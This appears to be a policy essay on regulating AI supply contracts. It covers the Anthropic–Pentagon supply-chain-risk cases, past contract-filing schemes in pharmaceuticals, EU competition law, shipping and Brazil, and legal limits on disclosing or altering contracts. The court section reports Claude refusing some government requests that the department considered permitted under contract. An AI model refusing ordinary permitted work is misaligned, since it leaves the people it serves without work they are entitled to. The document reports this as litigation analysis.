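The first case concerned a 2010 procurement law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation in March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition and that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

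The government's evidence changed during the case. Under Secretary Emil Michael first said that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, the government instead cited the risk that a future update might contain sabotage. But the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. Michael also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

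Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She did not order it to accept Anthropic's restrictions. Her ruling therefore protects a developer from some kinds of punishment for insisting on a safety term but does not help the developer keep the customer. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

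The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 sends challenges there. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

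On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers actions by "any person", including to "otherwise manipulate" a technology. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic's motives did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority also had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case, unlike the 2018 law, required a bad motive.

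The majority gave heavy weight to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude itself. The appeal record described Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a future model to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract.

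This argument treats a model's training and a developer's contract as parts of the same risk. A customer can still break a contractual use restriction, whereas a trained refusal may stop an operation without warning. The department had better grounds to worry about trained refusals. Yet most developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a military buyer could raise the same objection to almost any of them. Anthropic told the court that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

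The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and defence contractors can still use Claude for their other customers. But Anthropic estimated that the government's original measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A developer with less money or fewer other customers might drop a safety term rather than risk such measures. The department had also told Anthropic that Anthropic's competitors had never raised such concerns.

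Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court was likely to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

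## What happened when other industries had to file contracts for review?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over a contract the Pentagon meant to sign itself, but governments have also long reviewed contracts between other parties. American drug makers and shipping lines, companies across western Europe and Brazilian buyers of foreign technology have all had to send their agreements to an authority. These four schemes covered dealings between companies that remained separate, as most AI contracts do, whereas merger filings concern the purchase of a business. The schemes' aims were mainly economic, so they offer more evidence about how to run a contract review than about how to make AI safer.

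### Drug companies that paid to end a lawsuit

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a branded drug often has to fight the brand's owner over patents. The two sides can settle the case, and the settlement may set a date when the generic can go on sale. In a "pay-for-delay" deal, the brand's owner also pays the generic company to stay off the market longer than it otherwise might. Both companies gain, while patients and insurers pay more.

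The Medicare Modernization Act of 2003 requires companies to file certain drug-patent agreements, including settlements, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department within ten days of signing, according to the FTC's *Summary of Agreements Filed in FY 2005* (2006). Neither agency has to approve a settlement, and the parties can carry it out immediately. To stop a settlement that its staff think is illegal, the FTC has to bring a case. The filings are confidential, but the FTC's Bureau of Competition publishes yearly totals without naming companies or drugs.

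The table gives totals for selected fiscal years, which end in September, from the Federal Trade Commission's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*. The third column counts settlements that both paid the generic company and restricted its sales. The fourth column excludes settlements whose only payment was less than $7 million for legal fees.

| Fiscal year | Settlements filed | Payment and restricted sales | Same, without small legal-fee payments |
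|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2010 | 113 | 31 | 17 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2015 | 170 | 14 | 5 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

In June 2013 the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* that these payments can violate antitrust law. Within two years, suspected deals had fallen sharply by either count. The count in the third column later rose almost to its 2012 level, but by then nearly all the payments were for legal fees. Such payments averaged about $3.1 million in 2021, a modest sum for a drug company, and may often have been genuine contributions to the generic company's costs. Companies seem to have dropped most of the large payments but kept settling, and they filed more settlements in 2018 than in any other year.

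Filing alone did not cause this, because companies already had to file when the larger deals rose from none in 2004 to 33 in 2012. In 2005 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against one such deal, and companies may have concluded that they had little to fear from an agency that could read their settlements but lost in court.

The ruling may not account for the whole decline either. The fourth column fell by more than half between 2012 and 2013, although at least eight months of the 2013 fiscal year had passed before the Court ruled. Companies may have held back while they waited for the decision. Every company had to file both before and after *Actavis*, so there is no comparison group to isolate the effect of filing. From these numbers, I think filing helped indirectly, by showing the FTC which deals to challenge and how common they were. The companies in *Actavis* made their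 deal in 2006, the FTC sued in 2009, and the Supreme Court didn't rule until 2013.

Drug companies also found forms of payment that are harder to recognise. The Federal Trade Commission's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2017* describes a 2017 settlement in which the brand's owner gave the generic company five unrelated patents free of charge. In 2021 the commission's staff found "possible compensation" in 17 settlements. Some capped the quantity the generic company could sell, and two reduced the royalties it owed if the brand's owner launched its own generic version. Staff could not tell from the text whether such terms amounted to payment, because that depended on market conditions.

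Some of the payments were in separate documents. For 22 settlements in 2021, the same companies also signed at least one other agreement within 30 days, and in three cases the other agreement contained an explicit payment. Staff would have missed these payments if the rules had required companies to file only the settlement.

The public got this information much later than the agencies did. According to JD Supra, the FTC released its reports for 2018 to 2021 together in January 2025. Staff may well have read the filings promptly, but outsiders went years without current totals.

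### Europe's 37,450 cases

The European Commission ran a much larger scheme from 1962 to 2004. The treaty that founded the EU's predecessor prohibited agreements that restricted competition, except those that met four broad conditions, one of which was that consumers received a fair share of the benefits. Under Regulation 17, only the Commission could grant an exemption, and a company generally had to notify it of the agreement first. Notification was formally voluntary, but a company that did not notify risked its contract being void.

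The Commission had good reasons to want notifications. It knew little about the markets it was supposed to oversee, victims of anti-competitive agreements rarely complained, and Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law. An official advisory body warned in 1961 that the paperwork could distract the Commission from examining agreements in depth. By 1967 the Commission had a backlog of 37,450 cases, according to its *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999).

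A formal exemption required a published notice, consultation with the member states and a published decision. By the 1990s the Commission had to publish the notice and the decision in 11 languages. It could not do this for thousands of agreements, so it looked for ways to avoid individual decisions. It declared that agreements with negligible effects fell outside the prohibition. It also issued "block exemptions", which approved in advance all agreements in a category, such as franchising or technology licences, that met set conditions. Block exemptions greatly reduced the number of notifications.

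For the rest, officials relied heavily on comfort letters, which told a company that, on the information available, its agreement either did not restrict competition or qualified for an exemption. The Commission was sending 150 to 200 a year by the late 1990s, and it closed more than 90 per cent of notifications informally, with a letter or by filing the case away. The letters were quick, but they did not bind national courts, and competitors seldom had a chance to comment before officials sent one.

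The Commission found few harmful agreements this way. In more than 35 years, it prohibited a notified agreement without a third-party complaint only nine times. Schaub (1999), in *Modernization of EC Competition Law*, concluded that the system "hardly contributes to the protection of competition". He was the Commission's top competition official and was arguing for reform of the system, but the figure supports him. The figure leaves out companies that softened an agreement after talking to officials, or drafted it more carefully because they expected officials to read it, and those effects could have been substantial. Even so, companies almost never notified the most serious violations, such as secret price-fixing.

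Notification could also delay cases in national courts. A company facing such a case could notify its agreement to the European Commission, and the court might then have to wait, because it could not grant an exemption itself. In the decade to 1998, the Commission opened only 13 per cent of its new cases on its own initiative.

The Commission considered keeping a milder form of the notification system. Sharing the work with national authorities would have spread the notifications around without reducing their number. The Commission could also have treated an agreement as approved if officials raised no objection within six months, but it expected such easy approval to attract even more notifications. Regulation 1/2003 abolished the system from 1 May 2004. Companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and authorities and courts can intervene afterwards.

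Enforcement increased after notification ended in 2004. The European Commission's *Report on the functioning of Regulation 1/2003* (2009) counts 34 decisions fining cartels in the five years after abolition, compared with 18 decisions against cartels in all of the 1990s. The Commission acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the reform's effect from the effects of EU enlargement and its leniency policy for companies that confess. The increase had begun before 2004, with 27 such decisions in little more than four years. But ending notification evidently did not cripple enforcement, and by 2009 more than 20 member states had removed it from their own competition laws. A 2024 evaluation found the regulation's results "generally positive", according to Mondaq's *A New Dawn For Dawn Raids?*.

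The old system's one lasting benefit was the body of decisions from its early cases, which made the four conditions much easier for officials and companies to apply. Companies could assess their own agreements in 2004 partly because the Commission had spent four decades explaining what the law meant.

### A 45-day clock for shipping lines

Ocean carriers cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, such as sharing space on one another's ships. The United States exempts many of these agreements from antitrust law if the carriers file them with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), which regulates international shipping. Carriers therefore have a strong reason to file. The *Shipping Act of 1984* defines "agreement" to include oral understandings and any later change or cancellation, so carriers cannot avoid the duty to file by leaving a term out of the written text.

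The FMC announces each filing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agreement is public, but supporting business information stays confidential. An agreement normally takes effect 45 days after filing. If the FMC asks for more information, a new 45-day period begins when the carriers respond. According to the law on GovInfo, even an incomplete response starts this period if the carriers explain why it is incomplete. The FMC can shorten the wait at the carriers' request, but only a federal court in Washington can extend it. If carriers fail to supply what the FMC asked for, the court must extend the wait at the FMC's request until they have substantially complied.

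To block an agreement, the FMC must ask the same court for an injunction and show that the agreement is likely, by reducing competition, to cause "an unreasonable reduction in transportation service or an unreasonable increase in transportation cost", in the words of OpenJurist's *46 USC Appendix 1705*, an older version of the provision. It can seek the injunction at any time, including after the agreement has taken effect. It cannot approve an agreement for a trial period, because the law forbids it to limit an agreement to a fixed term.

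In 2013 the three largest container lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, filed an agreement with the FMC to pool ships on the main east–west routes. The FMC, which would have needed a court order to block the agreement, asked for more information and then let it take effect in March 2014. China's commerce ministry reviewed the same plan as a merger, which it could prohibit without going to court. It did so in June, and the lines abandoned the plan. The need for a court order probably explains only part of the difference, because the two authorities also applied different laws and had different national interests.

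The FMC tried to use its injunction power in *Federal Maritime Commission v. City of Los Angeles* (2009). It wanted to stop parts of a joint programme by two Californian ports to replace polluting trucks, which it thought would reduce competition and raise costs. The judge refused a preliminary injunction. The FMC's legal test did not include clean air, so the agency had to assess an agreement meant to protect public health by its effect on transport prices. AI developers that agreed on common safety terms could have the same problem with a competition authority.

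### Brazil's registration of technology contracts

Brazilian officials examined the terms more closely. For decades, a company that licensed technology from abroad had to register the contract with INPI, Brazil's patent and trademark office, before it could send royalties out of the country or deduct them from its taxable income. According to International Tax Review's *The deductibility of royalties paid abroad*, from 1992 this also applied to payments from a Brazilian company to a related company abroad, and those contracts had to be registered with the central bank as well.

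INPI checked whether the contract complied with tax and currency rules and gave its opinion on the payment terms. This was reasonable for a government that wanted to stop multinationals from moving profits abroad through inflated royalties. But INPI also pressed companies to accept other conditions. Swisscam's *Doing Business in Brazil*, a guide for investors, complains that these conditions often departed from what the law provided. Formally, INPI only registered contracts, but a company that needed to pay its supplier could hardly ignore its demands.

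INPI's categories also determined which deals were possible. According to Machado Meyer's *INPI changes procedures for technology and PI contracts*, INPI would not register a licence of know-how, which is technology that its owner protects through secrecy instead of a patent. AI developers protect model weights in much the same way, so a similar office today might have no category for a model licence.

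Companies generally could not pay royalties while INPI was still considering the contract, so a slow examination could delay payment as well as registration. Most of the published criticism comes from law firms and business groups, whose clients and members wanted lighter review. This criticism is good evidence that companies found the process burdensome, but weak evidence about whether the country gained or lost by it.

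The government then narrowed the review in stages. In July 2017, INPI stopped checking whether contracts complied with tax and currency law. According to Machado Meyer, INPI's legal advisers later accepted that a 2019 law on economic freedom applied to INPI. That law allows officials to revise private contracts only in exceptional cases. At the end of 2022, INPI simplified its procedures, and a new foreign-exchange law removed the need to register before paying royalties abroad. In 2023, INPI agreed to register know-how licences. The link to tax deductions ended in January 2024, as Kluwer Patent Blog's *Brazil implements changes to facilitate the recordal of IP agreements* (2023) had said it would.

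*Contract Registration with the BPTO*, by Ferreira Filho, Caffé and Abenza, reports that INPI, Brazil's patent office, still examines contracts and replaced its rules again in December 2025. But the register no longer gives officials much control over imported technology. Kangxin's *Key Developments and Trends from the BPTO Statistical Yearbook* reports that trademark licences and assignments made up 43.4 per cent of the contracts recorded in 2024, and that more of the technology contracts came from Brazil than from any other country.

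### The four designs compared

| Regime | Filing or approval | Scope | Legal test | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-patent settlements | Filing within ten days of signing; no wait | One type of dispute in one industry | Unsettled until 2013; since then, courts weigh the payment's effect on competition | Text confidential; yearly totals published |
| Regulation 17 | Approval needed for an exemption | Restrictive agreements in nearly all industries | Four broad conditions, clearer after decades of cases | Notices before formal decisions; comfort letters rarely public |
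| US shipping agreements | Filing, then usually a 45-day wait; only a court can block | Cooperation among carriers and ports | Unreasonable effect on transport service or cost | Agreement public; supporting information confidential |
| Brazilian technology contracts, before 2017 | Registration needed for payment abroad and tax deduction | Technology, trademark and franchise contracts in all industries | Tax and currency limits, plus conditions set by INPI's own practice | Basic details public; text confidential |

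Governments abandoned one of the two schemes that required approval and largely dismantled the other. These schemes also had the broadest scope, so it is hard to say whether the approval requirement or the scope did more damage. Scope probably mattered most in Europe, where the Commission received far more agreements than it could decide on. In Brazil, the main complaint was about what officials did with each contract, and a clearer legal test would have addressed much of it.

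The American schemes have lasted longer, perhaps because they demand less of officials. FTC and FMC staff can leave a harmless agreement alone without writing a decision on it. Companies also know that neither agency can hold up a deal indefinitely. But the agencies have to persuade a court before they can stop a harmful deal, and the drug cases show that many deals can go ahead in the meantime.

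When filed contracts are public, outsiders can help agencies review them. A shipper who sees a carriers' agreement in the Federal Register can tell the FMC how it would affect prices at a particular port. Nobody outside the agencies can comment on a drug settlement in this way, because those filings aren't public. But publication would be riskier for an AI contract that described how a data centre guards model weights.

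### Which lessons apply to AI contracts

The drug settlements suggest that reading contracts does little by itself if no law makes the harmful terms illegal. An official who received CoreWeave's full contract with OpenAI would find that CoreWeave cannot terminate it over misuse, but no rule requires that CoreWeave be able to. Filing could help lawmakers write such a rule, as long as they did not treat the filing requirement itself as the safeguard.

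The scope of a filing duty would be easier to control for AI than it was in Europe, because few companies train frontier models and few can supply them with enough computing power. If the duty covered only very large compute contracts and licences that hand over a copy of a frontier model, the number of filings would probably be closer to the FTC's 200 a year than to the Commission's thousands. Extending it to ordinary model access, which has many thousands of customers, would again produce more filings than regulators could handle. Amendments would also add to the total, since companies may sign repeatedly, as CoreWeave has with OpenAI.

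The filing duty would also have to cover related documents. Drug companies sometimes put a payment in a second agreement, and the parties to an AI contract could do something similar without bad intentions. CoreWeave and OpenAI, for example, gave their order forms and annexes priority over the main text. The Shipping Act's definition, which includes oral understandings and later changes, is a better model than a duty to file "the contract".

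When a contract should be filed depends on whether officials can undo the harm. A pay-for-delay deal does its damage over years, so a filing ten days after signing still leaves time to act. That is also true of most compute contracts, but not of a licence to hold a copy of a dangerous model, because the developer may be unable to recover the copy. Similarly, when the European Commission abolished notification, it wanted to keep prior review for large production joint ventures because it thought they would be difficult to unravel later.

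Europe's experience with cartels is only a limited warning for AI. Companies hid cartels because the agreements were illegal and easy to conceal. A compute contract worth billions of dollars is legal and hard to conceal, since investors, lenders and power companies usually know about it. A developer secretly renting capacity to a banned customer would still not file, so officials would need other ways to find such deals.

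Two conditions that made the drug filings workable are missing from AI. One is standard documents. In 2021, 167 settlements let the generic company start selling at a later date but before the patents expired, and 166 of them had a clause that moved the date up if certain events occurred. Staff who have read hundreds of similar settlements can quickly spot an unusual one. Even CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta differ on basic points, and with so few contracts to compare, officials would not know which was unusual.

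The other is a settled idea of harm. FTC staff look for a payment combined with a restriction on sales, and they can often find both in the text. No similar pair of clauses marks an AI contract as dangerous. A supplier with the right to cut off a developer immediately could stop a model that was attacking other computers, but could also shut down a hospital's software over a billing dispute. Officials with a vague duty to make contracts "safe" might, like INPI, ask for whichever terms they preferred.

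Officials might acquire the experience and the test by reading contracts for a few years, as the European Commission did. It would make sense to set an end date for such a scheme from the start and to exempt common types of contract as soon as officials understood them. The Commission introduced its block exemptions only after a backlog of filings had built up, and it kept the notification system for many years after it had stopped being useful.

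Results would be harder to publish for AI contracts than for drug settlements. The FTC can report that 11 of 199 drug settlements capped the generic company's sales without identifying the companies involved. There are so few frontier AI developers that even a simple total could identify one, a problem already evident in the FTC's report on AI partnerships.

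## What legal limits apply to reading, publishing and changing private contracts?

American courts seldom stop an agency from reading a private contract. They protect companies more against publication, and they usually expect clear authority from Congress before officials change a contract's terms. European courts are stricter about reading but follow a similar pattern.

### Reading a contract

The main American test for a compulsory demand for information comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to report in detail how they were obeying an earlier order, and the companies called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set three requirements: the inquiry must be within the agency's legal authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate without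 suspecting anyone, simply to assure itself that companies are obeying the law.

The FTC's orders about AI partnerships would pass this test easily, because they named the companies and asked for the agreements between them. A demand for every document that bears on AI safety might be too indefinite to pass. But most disputes would probably be about whether the agency's authority covers safety.

Outside a section 6(b) study, the FTC needs a possible breach of a law it enforces, usually section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

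Some safety problems fit this definition well. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court agreed that the FTC could treat a hotel group's weak computer security as an unfair practice. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), another appeals court upheld the FTC's case against a website that sold people's private phone records, even though the people harmed were not the website's customers. The FTC could make a similar argument if a model broke into a hospital's computers and harmed patients who had never used the model.

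A danger that nobody has yet observed, such as a future model helping to build a weapon, would be harder to call unfair, because the FTC would have to show that injury was likely. But courts rarely rule on an agency's legal theory before the agency has seen the documents, so the FTC could probably read a contract for safety reasons even if it later failed to prove a violation. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising tools for overseeing AI, but concludes that existing law cannot support a comprehensive system.

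A company must also have a chance to object to a demand for its records before it is punished for refusing. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and made refusal a crime. It held that hoteliers must first be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The FTC's procedures already give companies this chance. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but it had recognised only four, including firearms dealing and mining, and it refused to add hotels. AI developers would have a strong case that the exception does not cover them.

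A general duty to file documents by a known date is easier to defend than a surprise inspection. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a federal requirement that banks report large cash transactions.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. It does not cover a signed contract, which the company has shared with the other party. In the United States, a lawyer's memo on whether CoreWeave could suspend OpenAI's service might well be privileged, even if the lawyer worked in-house for one of the companies. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice has refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers, so the European Commission might be able to demand the memo if an in-house lawyer wrote it.

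European courts also look more closely at an authority's reasons. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the European Commission was investigating a suspected cartel and sent a cement company a very long questionnaire more than two years after its first inspections. The Court of Justice annulled the request because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for the company to judge whether the questions were necessary. A request under the AI Act that gave "safety" as its only reason would be open to the same objection. Officials would do better to cite a specific duty, such as the one to protect a model's physical infrastructure.

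The AI Act may not cover every contract a developer signs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, but that it is less certain whether it applies to purely internal models. A developer could therefore refuse to hand over a contract for machines that run only internal models. Some scholars argue, however, that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement has to wait until launch.

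California officials have less power to investigate under the state's frontier AI law, which has required developers to report certain critical incidents since January 2026. The state's emergency services office receives the reports, but the law does not authorise it to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended giving the office power to compel testimony and records, presumably including contracts. For now, investigators would have to rely on the general powers of the state's justice department and other agencies.

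### Keeping a contract confidential

Once a federal agency has a contract, anyone can request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts confidential commercial information. Lower courts had applied this exemption only when there was proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

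An agency could usually withhold the confidential terms of compute contracts from the public. CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta, for example, make their terms confidential, so an agency could withhold the passages that CoreWeave blacked out in its public filings, but not the text it left visible. Federal employees would often have to withhold such terms, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose many kinds of confidential business information without legal authority.

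Roughly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A discount or the design of a data centre's security system could qualify. A deadline for reporting a break-in probably has little value to a competitor, but an agency might still withhold it under *Argus Leader*. A journalist could respond that, since 2016, agencies have generally also had to foresee harm from releasing a document before withholding it.

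Congress could order an agency to publish the contracts, but the government might then have to compensate the companies. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto challenged the disclosure of research data it had submitted to register pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that publishing them can be a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation. The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy, so Monsanto could have a claim for data submitted in those years. After 1978 Monsanto knew that officials could disclose certain data and submitted it anyway to sell its products, so it had no claim for that data.

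A publication rule is therefore safer for future contracts than for those a company has already filed under a promise of secrecy, but it carries some risk even for future contracts. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, even though the companies were free to stop selling there.

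A newer ruling, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), is more favourable to disclosure. Oregon requires drug makers to report on certain large price increases, and it can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The trade association PhRMA claimed that any such publication would be an unlawful taking, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed with Judge Lucy Koh's majority opinion on other points but accepted this result because Oregon's trade-secret law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to PhRMA, and Oregon had published none of them.

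PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices asked for the federal government's views on 22 June 2026 (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*) and do not appear to have decided yet whether to take it. One question in the petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). A ruling against drug makers might not bind AI developers, who could argue that regulation of their industry is too recent for them to have expected publication.

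The AI company xAI has already used the takings argument in a lawsuit against a California law that took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not shown how its datasets differed from those of its competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. A company that wanted to keep a compute contract secret would likewise have to show which clauses gave it an advantage and why.

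In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain under the Act. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must keep it secure. Article 78(5) lets them share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. If such an agreement were in place, the FTC could learn about an American compute contract from EU officials.

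### When disclosure counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that California probably could not require certain pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortion services. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel a particular message, and few such laws survive it. They are more lenient with commercial speech, which includes many factual statements about products and transactions. They are often lenient with ordinary reports to an agency too, but they have not agreed on a single test.

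Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions show that disclosure laws can fail on free-speech grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a California law that required social-media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content and give the assessments to the state on request. The court applied strict scrutiny even though California had promised to keep the assessments confidential. Confidentiality may therefore protect trade secrets but still leave a disclosure law open to a free-speech challenge.

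Oregon's drug-price law also survived a First Amendment challenge. In *Stolfi*, Judge Koh treated the reports required by the law as commercial speech because they contained economic information about products on sale. The law also required companies to explain what had led to a price increase. Judge Bea objected that this requirement went beyond commercial speech, but he accepted the duty to report facts such as prices and sales revenue.

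Koh also noted that thousands of laws require companies to report to agencies, and she saw compelling reasons not to presume that all of them compel speech. She discussed *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied a very lenient test to reports that investment managers filed with the SEC. That court considered only disclosure to the agency and did not rule on publication, so the decision is especially relevant to a confidential filing system.

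On 9 November 2026, in a case about California's climate laws, the Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably could not make them report the emissions of independent suppliers and customers, or publish their views on climate-related financial risk. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* explains that the court considered the risk reports predictive, subjective and potentially ideological. One judge would have blocked the emissions reports as well.

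A similar distinction could apply to AI contracts. The text of a contract is a fact about a company's own business, so a duty to hand it over looks like the emissions reporting the court allowed. A duty to explain in writing how each clause might contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the risk reporting it blocked. Asking a cloud provider what its independent customers do with their models might also raise legal problems.

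Training-data disclosure is somewhere in between. In the xAI case, Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI might eventually win, because a fuller record might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and appeared sceptical of its arguments (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

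This reasoning could make it harder to require companies to publish compute contracts. Customers may want to know what went into a model, but few choose a model based on who can suspend its developer's cloud service. A government that required companies to publish suspension clauses would need to show how the public would use them. It could more easily justify requiring companies to file the clauses confidentially, by showing that its own officials need them.

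### Changing a contract

Agencies have less discretion when they change contracts. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers challenged a rule that could make them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The fisheries law did not clearly say whether the agency could require this. The Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, so judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable interpretation. Congress can still leave choices to an agency, but it has to do so by statute. An agency that required AI developers to hire outside evaluators could expect a similar lawsuit.

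The FTC has lost a case over private contracts. In 2024 it issued a rule against most non-compete clauses, which by its estimate bound about 30 million American workers. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside, finding that Congress had not given the FTC power to make substantive rules about unfair methods of competition. The agency dropped its appeal in 2025. It has clearer authority to make rules about unfair or deceptive practices, but must follow a slower procedure.

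The FTC can also order a single company to change its conduct, but the order must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data-security programme because the order did not clearly state what the company had to do or stop doing. An order to make a compute contract "reasonably safe" would have the same defect, while an order to remove a clause that bars a supplier from reporting incidents to regulators would be much clearer.

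Congress could give an agency express power over contract terms, as it has for wholesale electricity. Even with that power, electricity regulators have had to presume since two Supreme Court decisions in 1956 that a freely negotiated rate is lawful unless it seriously harms the public interest. Judges might expect similar restraint from an AI regulator unless Congress told it to intervene more readily.

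The Defense Production Act gives the President an unusually direct way to interfere with supply contracts, provided Congress has kept it in force. Under Title I, officials can require companies to fulfil certain contracts before others, and they have legal authority to allocate materials, services and facilities. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the government could in theory give scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Officials used the priority power to speed up the production of masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they would have less precedent for using Title I to slow down AI training.

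The US Constitution's Contracts Clause also forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". Courts first ask whether a law substantially impairs an existing contract, based partly on what the parties could reasonably have expected. If it does, the state must show that the law is an appropriate and reasonable way to serve a significant and legitimate public purpose. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that cancelled a former spouse's right to a life-insurance payout after a divorce, partly because the policyholder could easily restore it.

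A state law requiring incident notices in future compute contracts would not violate the Contracts Clause, because it would not alter any existing contract. A state law that released a developer from billions of dollars in payments whenever it paused training would substantially impair contracts already signed, and the state would need good evidence to defend it. The clause does not bind Congress. Courts usually uphold federal laws that change existing contracts if those laws have a rational purpose, although a company might seek compensation for property it loses.

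EU law protects contracts through the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Governments can limit this freedom by law for a public purpose if the limit is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let other channels show short news clips for little or no payment. The rule reduced the broadcaster's control over its contract but gave the public access to information.

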